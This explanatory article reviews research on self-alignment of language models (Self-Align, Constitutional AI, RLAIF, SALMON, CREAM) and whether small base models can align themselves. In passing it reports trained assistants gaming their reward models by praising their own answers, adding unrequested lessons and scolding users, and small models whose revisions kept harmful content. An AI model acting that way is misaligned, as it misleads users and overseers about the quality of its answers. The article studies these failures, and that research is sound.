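# How strong must a base model be before it can align itself?

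## What is self-alignment, and what does it ask of a model?

Self-alignment is a family of methods for training a language model to follow a short list of written principles, using answers, critiques or preference judgments that the model produces itself. People write the principles, and sometimes a few worked examples, and the model supplies most of the remaining training data. The appeal is that people can write a page of principles instead of making the tens of thousands of judgments ordinarily needed to turn a language model into an assistant. But poor answers and judgments make poor training data, so researchers often say that self-alignment works only when the underlying model is already capable. Testing that claim requires being clear about what the methods demand of the model at each step, what "capable" means, and what counts as success.

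### From base model to assistant

A language model begins as a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining. Like all training, it adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. A base model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning this way, but it continues text and does not reliably answer requests. After a question, it may write an answer or four more questions, as a web page might. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) says its pretrained model "does not yet follow instructions".

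Base models are capable of in-context learning. If the prompt contains instructions or a few examples of a task, the model tends to continue the pattern, with no change to its weights. Self-alignment depends heavily on this ability because it lets people steer a base model before any further training.

The usual next step is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on requests paired with good answers. Preference training follows, in which people compare answers to the same request and mark the better one. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes training a reward model, or preference model, to turn these choices into a score, then using reinforcement learning to push the assistant towards answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO)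 trains the assistant on the preference pairs without reinforcement learning against a reward model.

Written principles, sometimes called a constitution, replace part of the human work in this pipeline. Two early methods use principles this way, but they place rather different demands on the model.

### Self-Align: one request through four stages

*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-Align, a method used to turn LLaMA-65B into an assistant named Dromedary. LLaMA-65B is a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters and no instruction tuning or preference training. People supplied fewer than 300 lines of text: 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and 5 worked examples.

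A model with no live data has no access to today's weather in New York. When asked for it, plain LLaMA gave a made-up forecast, with wind, a high of 18 degrees Celsius and a low of 7.

The first stage generates requests, so users don't have to supply them. Of the seed prompts, 175 are general tasks from an earlier method, Self-Instruct. The other 20 illustrate kinds of question that a model without live data cannot answer or tends to get wrong. One of them, an example of a question that needs real-time information, asks about the weather in New York. The base model proposes new topics for each kind of question, then writes questions about them. Sun and colleagues generated 267,597 general prompts and 99,121 difficult ones this way. This stage requires little of the model, which only has to produce usable text in the right format, with some variety.

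In the second stage, the model answers requests. The prompt lists the 16 principles, then the five worked examples, then the new request. Each worked example includes "internal thoughts", a short passage before the answer that names the relevant principles. In an example about the weather, the thoughts cite the principles on being helpful, admitting ignorance and having no real-time information, and the answer recommends a local forecast. Given the New York request, the base model should reason the same way and decline to make up a forecast.

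This step of Self-Align requires the most from the model. Through in-context learning alone, the model has to pick the right principles out of the sixteen in the prompt, follow them, and produce a usable answer. The principles and examples also take up about 1,800 of the roughly 2,000 tokens LLaMA could process at once, so Sun and colleagues capped each output at 256 tokens.

The third stage, "principle engraving", moves the behaviour from the prompt into the weights. Sun and colleagues removed the principles, examples and internal thoughts, filtered out low-quality responses, and fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on the remaining 258,878 request-response pairs. The fine-tuned model should then respond to a request alone as the base model did with the full prompt, which makes this stage a form of self-distillation. The model must be able to generalise from these pairs to requests outside the training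 data.

The engraved model gave terse answers and sometimes recited encyclopedia passages without addressing the question. The fourth stage, "verbose cloning", is meant to fix this. The engraved model is prompted with human-written text to give fuller answers, and a fresh copy of the base model is trained on 358,777 of them. As before, the model mainly has to produce usable answers, but now they must be longer.

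The finished Dromedary still failed the question about New York's weather, giving the city's population and land area instead. When asked who Zhiqing Sun is (the paper's first author), it invented a biography, even though that question is among the five worked examples. Perhaps the second-stage answers to such questions were already bad, or perhaps they were good but the model did not learn them during fine-tuning. The published examples are not enough to tell which, and the two explanations point to different weaknesses in the model.

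During these four stages, the model never critiques a finished answer or compares two answers under a principle. So if weak models fail at Self-Align, poor criticism cannot be the direct cause.

### Constitutional AI: critique, revision and AI feedback

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a method meant to train a harmless assistant without any human labels identifying harmful outputs. Criticism and comparison are central to the method, which has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage.

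In the paper's example of the supervised stage, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The initial model has had RLHF only for helpfulness, so it complies and recommends an app. It then receives a fixed instruction to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and writes a critique saying that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. After a second instruction to remove the harmful content, it writes a new answer that advises against the hack and warns of legal trouble. Spotting a fault for the critique and repairing it in the revision are not quite the same skill. Bai and colleagues found that their largest model's critiques were often inaccurate, but its revisions still generally reduced the harm.

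The cycle ran four times for each prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, or the reverse, until Bai and colleagues added worked examples of both to the prompt. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, which came from 182,831 prompts. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and a model wrote the rest. To preserve helpfulness, they also trained it on ordinary answers from the helpful RLHF model.

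In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to a provocative prompt. Suppose that for the wifi request one answer explains why it will not help and the other lets slip a method. A judge model receives the conversation, a principle (for instance, a question about which response is less harmful) and the two answers as options A and B. For the standard version of the method the judge was a pretrained model, with a few worked examples in its prompt. It does not need to write an opinion. Bai and colleagues read off the probabilities that it assigns to the two options and normalise them:

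label for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the judge gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label is 0.75, a moderately confident preference for A. The judge needs to choose well between two answers on average, across many thousands of pairs, and when it is unsure, the label can reflect that.

These labels are AI feedback. Bai and colleagues mixed 182,831 of them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used its score as the reward for reinforcement learning, a procedure known as RLAIF. The model learns less directly here than in Self-Align. If the judge makes a systematic error, the preference model learns it, and reinforcement learning then rewards responses that reflect it. Even with a competent judge, too much of this training produced models that scolded users or added stock reassurances.

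The two methods differ most in their starting models. Self-Align begins with a bare base model, while Constitutional AI takes its critiques and revisions from a model already trained with human feedback to be helpful. Bai and colleagues describe any model trained to follow instructions as a suitable starting point. Human feedback also enters through the helpful answers in the fine-tuning data and the helpfulness comparisons used to train the preference model. Sun and colleagues likewise write that the self-critique approach "necessitates RLHF warm-up". A success for Constitutional AI at some size is therefore not evidence that a bare base model of that size could do the same, except in the judging step, which Bai and colleagues did give to a pretrained model.

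### What "strong" measures

People most often describe a model's strength by its parameter count. A "7B" model, for example, has seven billion parameters. This number is easy to find, but it doesn't indicate how much text the model was trained on.

Pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, takes account of both. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the standard approximation:

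compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six counts the operations per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embedding parameters, the tables that convert tokens into numbers, while *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) applies the same formula to total parameters. The difference hardly matters for rough comparisons. For 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the figure the Llama Team reports for its largest Llama 3 model.

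Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B are similar in size, but Llama 3 8B had between eight and nine times the training compute, nearly all of it due to extra text. Llama 2 7B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its compute is 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 8.4 × 10²². Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion, which gives 7.2 × 10²³. The table adds two larger models and scores on MMLU, a common multiple-choice benchmark covering many school and professional subjects. The score for LLaMA 65B comes from Touvron and colleagues, and the others come from Meta's model card for Llama 3 8B.

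| Base model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Compute (operations) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2.0 trillion | 0.8 × 10²³ | 45.7 |
| LLaMA 65B | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 63.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 69.7 |

Sun and colleagues demonstrated Self-Align on LLaMA 65B. A year later, a model with an eighth as many parameters had used more training compute and scored higher on MMLU. The Qwen Team trained every Qwen3 model on about 36 trillion tokens (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025), so the 8B model used about 21 times the training compute of Llama 2 7B. The team rates the base version of that 8B model as comparable to its own previous 14B model. Any threshold stated in parameters therefore needs a date and a model family.

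Compute is also an imperfect measure, because it ignores the quality of the text and treats an operation spent on a larger model as equal to one spent on more text for a small model. Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but the result depends on which ability they test. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposes a measure called capability density, meaning ability per parameter, and argues that it has risen quickly over time. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the doubling time at about three and a half months for skills such as reasoning and instruction following, but shows that factual knowledge has not followed this trend. Li tested a wide range of models on 1,400 factual questions of graded obscurity. Across 100 openly available models with known release dates, parameter count predicted the score, and newer models did not score significantly higher than older ones of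 the same size.

In Meta's model card, Llama 3 8B beats Llama 2 13B by about 13 points on MMLU but scores slightly lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall (78.5 against 79.6). If self-alignment depends mainly on following instructions, a recent 8B model may well have the ability that only a much larger model had in 2023, but if it depends on how much the model knows, parameter count still matters a great deal.

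Parameter count is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion per token. The compute formula should use the smaller number, because the inactive parameters add no computation. Li finds that the total count predicts factual knowledge better than the active count does.

The term "base model" also covers models that have already practiced answering questions. The Qwen Team used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of pretraining text, including instructions and question-answering. For the Trinity models, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, partly by converting web pages into pairs of questions and answers. Models like these still count as base models because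 they have only been trained to predict text, but they begin self-alignment with more practice at answering questions than LLaMA-65B had.

### Three senses of "works"

The claim that self-alignment works, or fails, for models of a certain strength can mean at least three things.

The weakest sense is that the procedure runs, even if it teaches the model nothing. The model writes requests and answers in the expected format, it produces actual critiques, and it still writes coherent text after training. One way to fail is degeneration, in which a model trained on its own output starts producing repetitive or broken text.

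In a more demanding sense, self-alignment requires a model to improve on its starting point. For Self-Align, that is LLaMA-65B before fine-tuning. For Constitutional AI, it could be either the pretrained model that is fine-tuned or the helpful RLHF model that writes the revisions. Whether the resulting model improved depends on which of these it is compared with and which quality is measured. After the supervised stage, it was more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model, but more harmless and less helpful than the helpful RLHF model.

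In the most demanding sense, a self-aligned model must match one trained on human feedback. A fair test uses the same base model for both, as Bai and colleagues did when they compared AI feedback with human feedback on models of the same size. Sun and colleagues compared Dromedary with ChatGPT, which differed in both base model and training method, so either difference could explain Dromedary's lower scores on open-ended questions. A small model can do badly in such a comparison and still have improved by aligning itself.

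## Did the first experiments show that size matters?

The experiments that established self-alignment, from 2022 and 2023, give good evidence that larger models are better at judging answers, but much less evidence that they are better at aligning themselves. None of the experiments identified a size below which the methods stop working, and two of the four main ones used only one model size.

### Recognising harm at different sizes

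Before training anything, Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could make the judgments that Constitutional AI requires. They used 438 comparisons, each with a conversation and two possible replies, one of which the researchers considered more helpful, honest or harmless. Models could already pick the better reply well over 90% of the time on 221 comparisons from earlier work, so Bai and colleagues wrote 217 harder ones. Most of these test subtle judgments about harm. Some pair an evasive reply with a harmless, useful one, which counts as correct.

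In the test, preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels scored both replies, while pretrained models and models trained with RLHF only for helpfulness answered a multiple-choice question. Accuracy rose as models became more capable. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before choosing, improved the larger models' accuracy considerably, and averaging over five such chains improved it slightly more. Bai and colleagues predicted from this trend that models larger than 52B, the largest size they tested, would be competitive with preference models trained on human feedback.

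That forecast is about accuracy on a test, not the quality of an assistant trained on the judge's labels. The test also has only 438 questions, so a judge whose true accuracy is 85% could easily score three points higher or lower by luck. The results can therefore show a broad upward trend but could not locate a narrow step between two neighbouring sizes.

Work on models larger than 52B followed within a year. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) includes a 175B assistant trained with AI feedback on harmlessness. As in the original method, its helpfulness data came from people, so this work doesn't show that a model of that size can do all the judging itself.

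Bai and colleagues also tested harm recognition more directly. They collected 254 conversations that two people had independently rated at the same extreme of a harmfulness scale, half of them harmful and half not, and asked models whether the assistant had behaved harmfully. A second set of 287 harmful conversations required the model to pick the type of harm from nine labels. More capable models again did better on both tasks. In the first task, the person was usually trying to provoke the assistant, so the model had to judge the assistant's reply separately from the person's request. Bai and colleagues suspected that this made the task harder for small models. If so, some of the small models' errors came from confusing the person's behaviour with the assistant's, rather than from failing to recognise harm. Worked examples in the prompt and chain of thought both raised accuracy significantly,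 so testing a model with the question alone underestimates how well it can judge harm.

### From better judgments to better assistants

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers evaluate the finished assistants by holding open-ended conversations and choosing between replies from two models at each turn. The workers made 10,274 comparisons on helpfulness and 8,135 on harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models. Bai and colleagues converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Only the differences between Elo scores matter. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

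Bai and colleagues compared models of several sizes, but they drew conclusions about training methods. Models trained with AI feedback were significantly more harmless than models that had only been through the supervised stage, and more harmless than the RLHF models. They don't identify a size at which constitutional training begins to help. They do report one difference between sizes in the supervised stage, where writing a critique before the revision made small models more harmless but made no noticeable difference for large ones.

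The advantage over human feedback also came partly from a change of instructions. For the final tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explains its objection over one that dodges the question, if both were equally harmless. The model trained on human feedback used labels collected earlier, when workers had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion, so it was trained for a somewhat different goal. This weakens the claim that AI labels were as good as human ones, though it doesn't cast doubt on the improvement over the supervised stage.

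Better judging also didn't clearly produce better assistants. Chain of thought had clearly improved accuracy on the 438 comparisons, yet the assistant trained with it seemed only slightly more harmless than the one trained without it, and slightly less helpful. One problem was overconfidence. After writing an argument for option A, the judge would give A a probability close to 1, and assistants trained on such labels learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by forcing every label into the range from 0.4 to 0.6, so that a probability of 0.98 became 0.6. This kept the judge's choice of the better answer but limited the confidence of the training label. The labels also depended partly on human feedback, because the judge that wrote the reasoning was the helpful RLHF model, which produced better written reasoning than the pretrained one.

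Models of 52B, the size for which Bai and colleagues give detailed reinforcement learning results, still scolded users and gave stock reassurances when over-trained. Variants of "you are valid, valued, and cared for" turned up in answers to most provocative prompts. One assistant, asked whether white people are superior to other races, firmly rejected the idea and then told the user that they were "valued and worthy exactly as you are". Reassurance presumably raised the preference model's score whether or not it suited the question. Two changes seemed to help, though both depended on people noticing the problem. One was to rewrite the principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, and the other was to draw on all 16 principles for the labels instead of using the same one throughout.

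### Can a small model learn from a judge its own size?

Google researchers produced the most direct early evidence on small judges. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used three sizes of PaLM 2 as judges: Large, Small and Extra-Small. The paper doesn't give their parameter counts. All three had been instruction-tuned, though not trained with reinforcement learning, so none was a base model.

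The size comparison used summaries of Reddit posts. Lee and colleagues gave each judge a post with two candidate summaries and took its probabilities for "1" and "2" as its preference, much as in Constitutional AI. They then repeated this with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the results. Agreement is the share of pairs in which the judge and a human annotator preferred the same summary, so guessing would give about 50%. The table also shows how often a judge chose the same position after the swap, and therefore a different summary.

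| Judge | Agreement with people | Same position chosen after swap | Position favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |

For more than half of the pairs, the Extra-Small judge picked whichever summary came second. Averaging over both orders removes much of this bias but can leave a weak signal. Suppose the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.8 when A comes second, and gives summary B 0.7 when B comes second. A then gets 0.3 when it comes first, so its average is (0.8 + 0.3) / 2, or 0.55. This is a slight preference for A, much smaller than the bias toward the second summary.

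Lee and colleagues compare the Large judge's 78.0% with an estimate that human annotators agree with one another 73–77% of the time on this dataset. The comparison favors the model because they tested the judges only on pairs for which the annotator had expressed high confidence, while the human estimate is for the dataset in general. The ranking of the three judges is more reliable, since they all judged the same pairs.

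For self-alignment, it matters more whether a judge with 62.7% agreement can still produce useful training data. Lee and colleagues had the Extra-Small judge label pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train another Extra-Small model. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of the starting model 68% of the time. With labels from the Large judge, they did so 71% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Reinforcement learning had also made the summaries longer, which can sway human raters. After a correction for length, both figures fell to 59%. The correction is rough, but it leaves no sign that the Large judge's 15-point lead in agreement produced a better summariser.

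A likely reason is that reinforcement learning doesn't depend on any single label. The reward model learns from tens of thousands of comparisons, and errors with no consistent pattern partly cancel out. Position bias is fairly harmless here because, once the order has been swapped, it mostly makes labels vague instead of consistently wrong. The reward model trained on the Extra-Small judge's labels still matched human preferences less often than the one trained on the Large judge's (66.4% against 74.2%), but it was evidently right often enough to guide the training.

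Agreement still matters to some degree. Lee and colleagues separately trained two models that differed only in how well their labels agreed with people, and the one with better labels won significantly more often. Oddly, its reward model was less accurate at predicting human preferences. Lee and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from only two models, but the result is a reason not to infer an assistant's quality from the accuracy of its reward model.

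Using a judge of the same size is not quite the same as self-improvement. In the summary experiment, the judge was a general instruction-tuned model, while the model in training had first learned from human-written summaries. Lee and colleagues ran a stricter test on helpful dialogue, in which the judge and the starting model were the same checkpoint, meaning an identical set of weights. They also dropped the reward model. The judge rated each answer directly from 1 to 10, and its reward was the average of the ten scores weighted by their probabilities:

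score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

For example, if the judge puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8, the score is 7.5. Lee and colleagues then rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1. After a model of the smallest size in the study was trained on its own ratings, people preferred it to its starting point 66% of the time.

The model had some outside help, starting with instruction tuning before the experiment. Lee and colleagues also chose the final version of each trained model by having another language model compare candidates with the starting point, then reading about a dozen examples themselves. The judge's prompt asked for a rating of helpfulness and honesty, without a longer list of principles. The experiment therefore shows that a small instruction-tuned model can benefit from its own feedback, but leaves open whether a small base model could get that far without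 help.

The paper's best-known result bears less on self-alignment, because the feedback came from a much stronger model than the one being trained. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, and the model in training was PaLM 2 Extra-Small. AI feedback matched human feedback on summaries and helpful dialogue, and beat it on harmless dialogue, where people rated 88% of answers harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback.

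### Dromedary and Dromedary-2

Bai and colleagues expected that a pretrained model with extensive prompting could learn to be helpful without human feedback, but they left this to future work. Sun and colleagues tried it by applying their Self-Align method to LLaMA-65B, which produced Dromedary. Meta had released LLaMA in sizes from 7B to 65B, so they could have compared sizes, but they report Self-Align only for the largest.

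At 65 billion parameters, the method clearly improved on the base model, but not evenly. One test used the earlier set of comparisons on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Bai and colleagues had found too easy. The base model, LLaMA-65B, chose the better reply 77% of the time, and the finished model, Dromedary, did so 83% of the time. Accuracy on harmlessness rose from 71% to 91%, while accuracy on helpfulness and honesty rose by two points each. Each category had about 50 comparisons, so two points amount to one question, and only the harmlessness gain is too large to attribute to chance.

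Sun and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to draw out false answers. The share of truthful answers rose from 57% for LLaMA-65B to 72% for Dromedary, and the share that were both truthful and informative rose from 53% to 61%. Vicuna, a 13B model fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, reached 84% on both measures, so a 13B model could learn to give such answers when a stronger model supplied the examples. If small models do fail at Self-Align, it is unlikely to be because they are too small to learn the behaviour. A more plausible cause is the quality of the examples they write for themselves.

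The same group then added reinforcement learning in *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023). They trained LLaMA-2-70B with an improved version of Self-Align, then against a reward model that takes written principles as input, to produce an assistant called Dromedary-2. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the model scored 6.91 before reinforcement learning and 7.37 after. Most of the gain came in the second turn, where the score rose from 6.34 to 6.96.

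Meta's own assistant, LLaMA-2-Chat-70B, scored 6.88 after training on more than a million human preferences. It has the same base model as Dromedary-2, so this comparison is fairer than the one between the first Dromedary and ChatGPT. It suggests that Self-Align alone could match extensive human feedback at this size. But on AlpacaEval, another benchmark graded by GPT-4, LLaMA-2-Chat-70B did better, beating a reference model in 92.7% of comparisons, against 88.3% for Dromedary-2.

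Dromedary-2 also relied on more outside help than its headline figures suggest. The SALMON paper lists six human demonstrations and no preference annotations, but this is accurate only for material written for the project. The first Dromedary wrote its own requests, whereas for Dromedary-2 Sun and colleagues took about 150,000 from existing collections, including 90,000 from ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. They also pretrained the reward model on 160,000 human preferences from Anthropic and 160,000 preferences from a Stanford dataset.

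Training on preference data greatly improved judging. Sun and colleagues asked Dromedary-2, before reinforcement learning, to pick the more harmless of two answers from Anthropic's test set. It agreed with people 54.3% of the time, barely better than chance. The reward model reached 70.3% after pretraining on human and Stanford preferences. It reached 71.2% after further training on the model's own judgments with safety principles in the prompt, a gain of only about one point. The test answers come from the same Anthropic collection as half of the pretraining data, which gives the reward model an advantage.

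A 70B model that does little better than chance at judging harm is hard to reconcile with any simple rule about size. PaLM 2 Large, asked a similarly plain question, agreed with people about 70% of the time on harmlessness comparisons from the same Anthropic collection. The 15-point gap is only a rough comparison because the two experiments used different samples and prompts. But both models were large by 2023 standards, and instruction tuning, prompt wording or pretraining data could each explain some of the difference.

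Like the 52B models, Dromedary-2 learned to earn reward without giving better answers. In early runs it gave general advice instead of concrete solutions, added unrequested lessons after solving a maths problem, and praised its own answers. Sun and colleagues measured the effect of self-praise by adding a flattering sentence to answers to fool the reward model. The reward model agreed with the human choice only 17.3% of the time when guided by helpfulness principles. Agreement rose to 89.8% when it was given the rule that an assistant should not comment on its own response. The reward model followed this rule well, but people had to notice the problem and write the rule. Sun and colleagues also added bonuses to the reward for length and for multilingual answers. The gain on MT-Bench therefore reflects human preference data and human troubleshooting as well as the judgment of LLaMA-2-70B.

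### What success at one size says about a threshold

Finding a threshold would require running the same procedure on base models of different strengths and measuring how much each improves on its own starting point. Success at a single size can only set an upper limit. Any threshold for Self-Align within the first LLaMA family is at or below 65B, but the Dromedary results are equally compatible with a threshold of 60B, 7B or none at all. The LLaMA-2-70B result is no more informative about smaller models.

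The two base models also differed in more than size. LLaMA-2-70B had only slightly more parameters than LLaMA-65B but about 50% more pretraining compute. On the easier set of comparisons, it scored 86% before any alignment, against 77% for LLaMA-65B. Sun and colleagues applied SALMON directly to LLaMA-2-70B, using separate sets of principles for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Overall accuracy was 84%, 84% and 88% respectively. The stronger model had little left to gain on this test, so a small improvement does not necessarily mean that a base model was too weak.

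Both Dromedary papers name the base model's knowledge as a limit. The first warns that this knowledge may be incomplete or out of date, and the second, SALMON, warns that the model's inherent limitations carry over into the finished assistant. These cautions are reasonable, but neither paper tests them by comparing base models that know different amounts. SALMON suggests that weaknesses in the reward model are another source of false statements and reasoning errors.

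The experiments that did vary size leave the question open for other reasons. Constitutional AI relied on human feedback for helpfulness, so even a clear failure at a small size would not have shown what the base model itself lacked. In the PaLM 2 experiments, agreement fell by 4 points from Large to Small and by 11 from Small to Extra-Small, but without parameter counts it is impossible to tell whether the decline was steady or sudden. Small base models remained largely untested, and *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) still described the information on Constitutional AI at sizes well below 52B as limited.

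## What happens when small models try to align themselves?

Researchers have tried most of the main self-alignment methods on models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer. Some models got worse, some barely changed, and several clearly improved. In most of the successes, a stronger model or a human dataset supplied part of the feedback, so it is hard to tell how much the small model contributed. The failures are also hard to interpret, because researchers rarely ran the same procedure on a larger model.

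### Constitutional AI on an 8B model

*Constitution or Collapse?* reports the failure most directly relevant to the threshold claim. In it, Xue Zhang applied Constitutional AI to Llama 3 8B. Zhang first instruction-tuned the model on Alpaca-GPT4, a dataset of requests with answers written by GPT-4. The model then answered provocative questions from an Anthropic dataset, criticised each answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. Zhang fine-tuned the model on 10,000 of the roughly 11,000 resulting conversations. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model answered each question twice, and GPT-4o, a much stronger model, picked the less harmful answer. Zhang used about 5,000 of these choices as preference pairs for DPO.

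The finished model was safer. It gave harmful answers to 42% of the requests in HeX-PHI, a set of harmful requests, down from 71%. It was also less helpful, with its average MT-Bench score falling from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of that loss came in the second turn of the conversation, where the score fell by one point, compared with 0.2 in the first.

The model had also degenerated into repetition. Some of its answers ended by wishing the user a great day and offering further help, again and again. Zhang traced this to the revisions used for fine-tuning, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. The model had apparently learned to repeat emojis and generalized this to whole sentences.

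Zhang concludes that self-improvement is "an emergent property", like reasoning and mathematical ability, and that larger models do not have this problem. The experiment cannot support this conclusion because Zhang did not run a larger model. Zhang instead compares the results with Anthropic's 52B model, but the two projects differed in much more than size. Bai and colleagues began with a model trained on human feedback and added ordinary helpful answers to the fine-tuning data. Zhang fine-tuned on revised answers to harmful questions, which could explain much of the lost helpfulness regardless of model size. The 52B models also repeated stock phrases when over-trained.

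The experiment was also only partly a test of self-improvement. GPT-4 wrote the instruction data and GPT-4o supplied the preferences, while the 8B model wrote the answers, critiques and revisions. Zhang compared the instruction-tuned starting model with the final one but gave no scores for the stage in between, so the fall in attack success could be due mostly to the model's own revisions or mostly to GPT-4o's choices. The degeneration came from junk that nobody had removed from the revisions. This shows a weakness in writing clean text, but is little evidence of whether the model can recognise harm.

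Zhang suggested having a stronger model clean the data, then tried this in a follow-up, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. GPT-4o-mini deleted repeated sentences, emojis, stray characters and broken endings from about 22,000 responses, with instructions to preserve the meaning so that a refusal stayed a refusal. It cleaned the revisions before fine-tuning. Later, it also cleaned the pairs of answers before GPT-4o judged them, because a model fine-tuned on clean text can still produce some repetition.

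Training on the cleaned data went smoothly. During DPO, the share of pairs in which the model favoured the chosen answer rose from 32% to 68%. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its next-token predictions are, fell only from 1.20 to 1.14. A model stuck in a loop should have entropy close to zero.

Smooth training is weak evidence of a good assistant, though. Zhang describes the training curves as matching the healthy portion of those from the earlier run, which produced the looping model. Zhang reports no MT-Bench score, attack success rate or count of looping answers for the finished model, and did not repeat the run on uncleaned data for comparison. The original plan also included a version cleaned by simple rules, which would have shown whether the cleaning needed a stronger model, since deleting repeated emojis may not require one.

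A smaller experiment, described in the blog post *Constitutional AI from Base Models*, used much less outside help. It began with the base version of Llama 3.2 3B and six helpful answers written by a person. The model answered questions, criticised and revised its answers under 18 principles, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the revisions. Over ten repetitions with 24 test prompts, the attack success rate was 88.75% before the preference training and 87.92% after it, a difference of two successful attacks out of 240. The preference data consisted of only 42 pairs, so the result is almost no evidence of what a 3B model could do with more data.

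### Missing the harm, or finding it and leaving it in

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested critique and revision without training. They used four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had been modified to stop them refusing harmful requests. Each model answered 90 harmful prompts from the HarmBench collection, then criticised and rewrote its own answers.

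Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B mostly failed at detection. Their critiques often missed the harm, and some suggested changes that could make a harmful answer more dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B more often failed at repair. It identified the problem but added warnings instead of removing the harmful content.

The two Llama-based models still reduced harm the most. The better of them was R1-Llama, an 8B Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. It removed all harmful content in several of the six categories. Where it failed, it either missed harm or repaired it poorly.

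These failures would do different damage in training. If a critique misses the harm, the harmful answer is likely to enter the training data largely unchanged. If the revision fails, the model learns to give dangerous instructions with a warning attached. A better judge would reduce missed harm, but it would do little for a model that already identifies the harm and revises the answer badly. For Llama-3.1-8B, a clearer instruction to refuse might help more, although the revision prompt already asked for a polite refusal when the question itself was harmful.

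Neither size nor general ability explains the ranking. Gemma-2 was the largest of the four models, and R1-Llama, which did best, scored only 55.7 on MMLU, while the others scored 68 to 71. Removing the refusals may explain more, because it damaged some models more than others. On a test of everyday moral judgment, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and it almost always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong. Yet it answered 82% of multiple-choice questions about illegal activities correctly. It had kept considerable knowledge about harm that it did not apply when writing a critique.

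### When a model scores its own answers

In Zhang's experiments, GPT-4o chose between the answers. In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model being trained does this itself. It writes several answers to a request and is prompted to assess and score each one. DPO then trains it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest, and the updated model repeats the process.

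Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, suggest that scoring by prompt may be feasible only for larger models, such as a 70B Llama. They worked with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of about 7B and calculated the scores from probabilities instead:

score = log(probability under the current model) − log(probability under the initial model)

An answer scores highly if training has made the model more likely to write it. An answer that has become twice as likely, for example, scores log 2, or about 0.69.

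Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on about 3,400 human-annotated examples. They then ran two rounds of self-rewarding on 21,000 prompts taken from those examples and from the training sets of five benchmarks, which consist mostly of science, common sense and mathematics questions. The table shows average accuracy on the five test sets.

| Stage of training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
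| After the human examples | 49.4% | 80.2% |
| After two rounds of plain self-rewarding | 40.1% | 80.7% |
| After two rounds with an external reward model | 59.4% | 82.1% |
| After two rounds of CREAM | 50.5% | 83.4% |

Plain self-rewarding lowered Llama 2's score by nine points and left Llama 3's roughly unchanged. The two models are similar in size, but Llama 3 had far more pretraining compute and started with much higher scores. This is some of the better evidence that a base model's strength matters separately from its parameter count, though the two models differ in other ways too.

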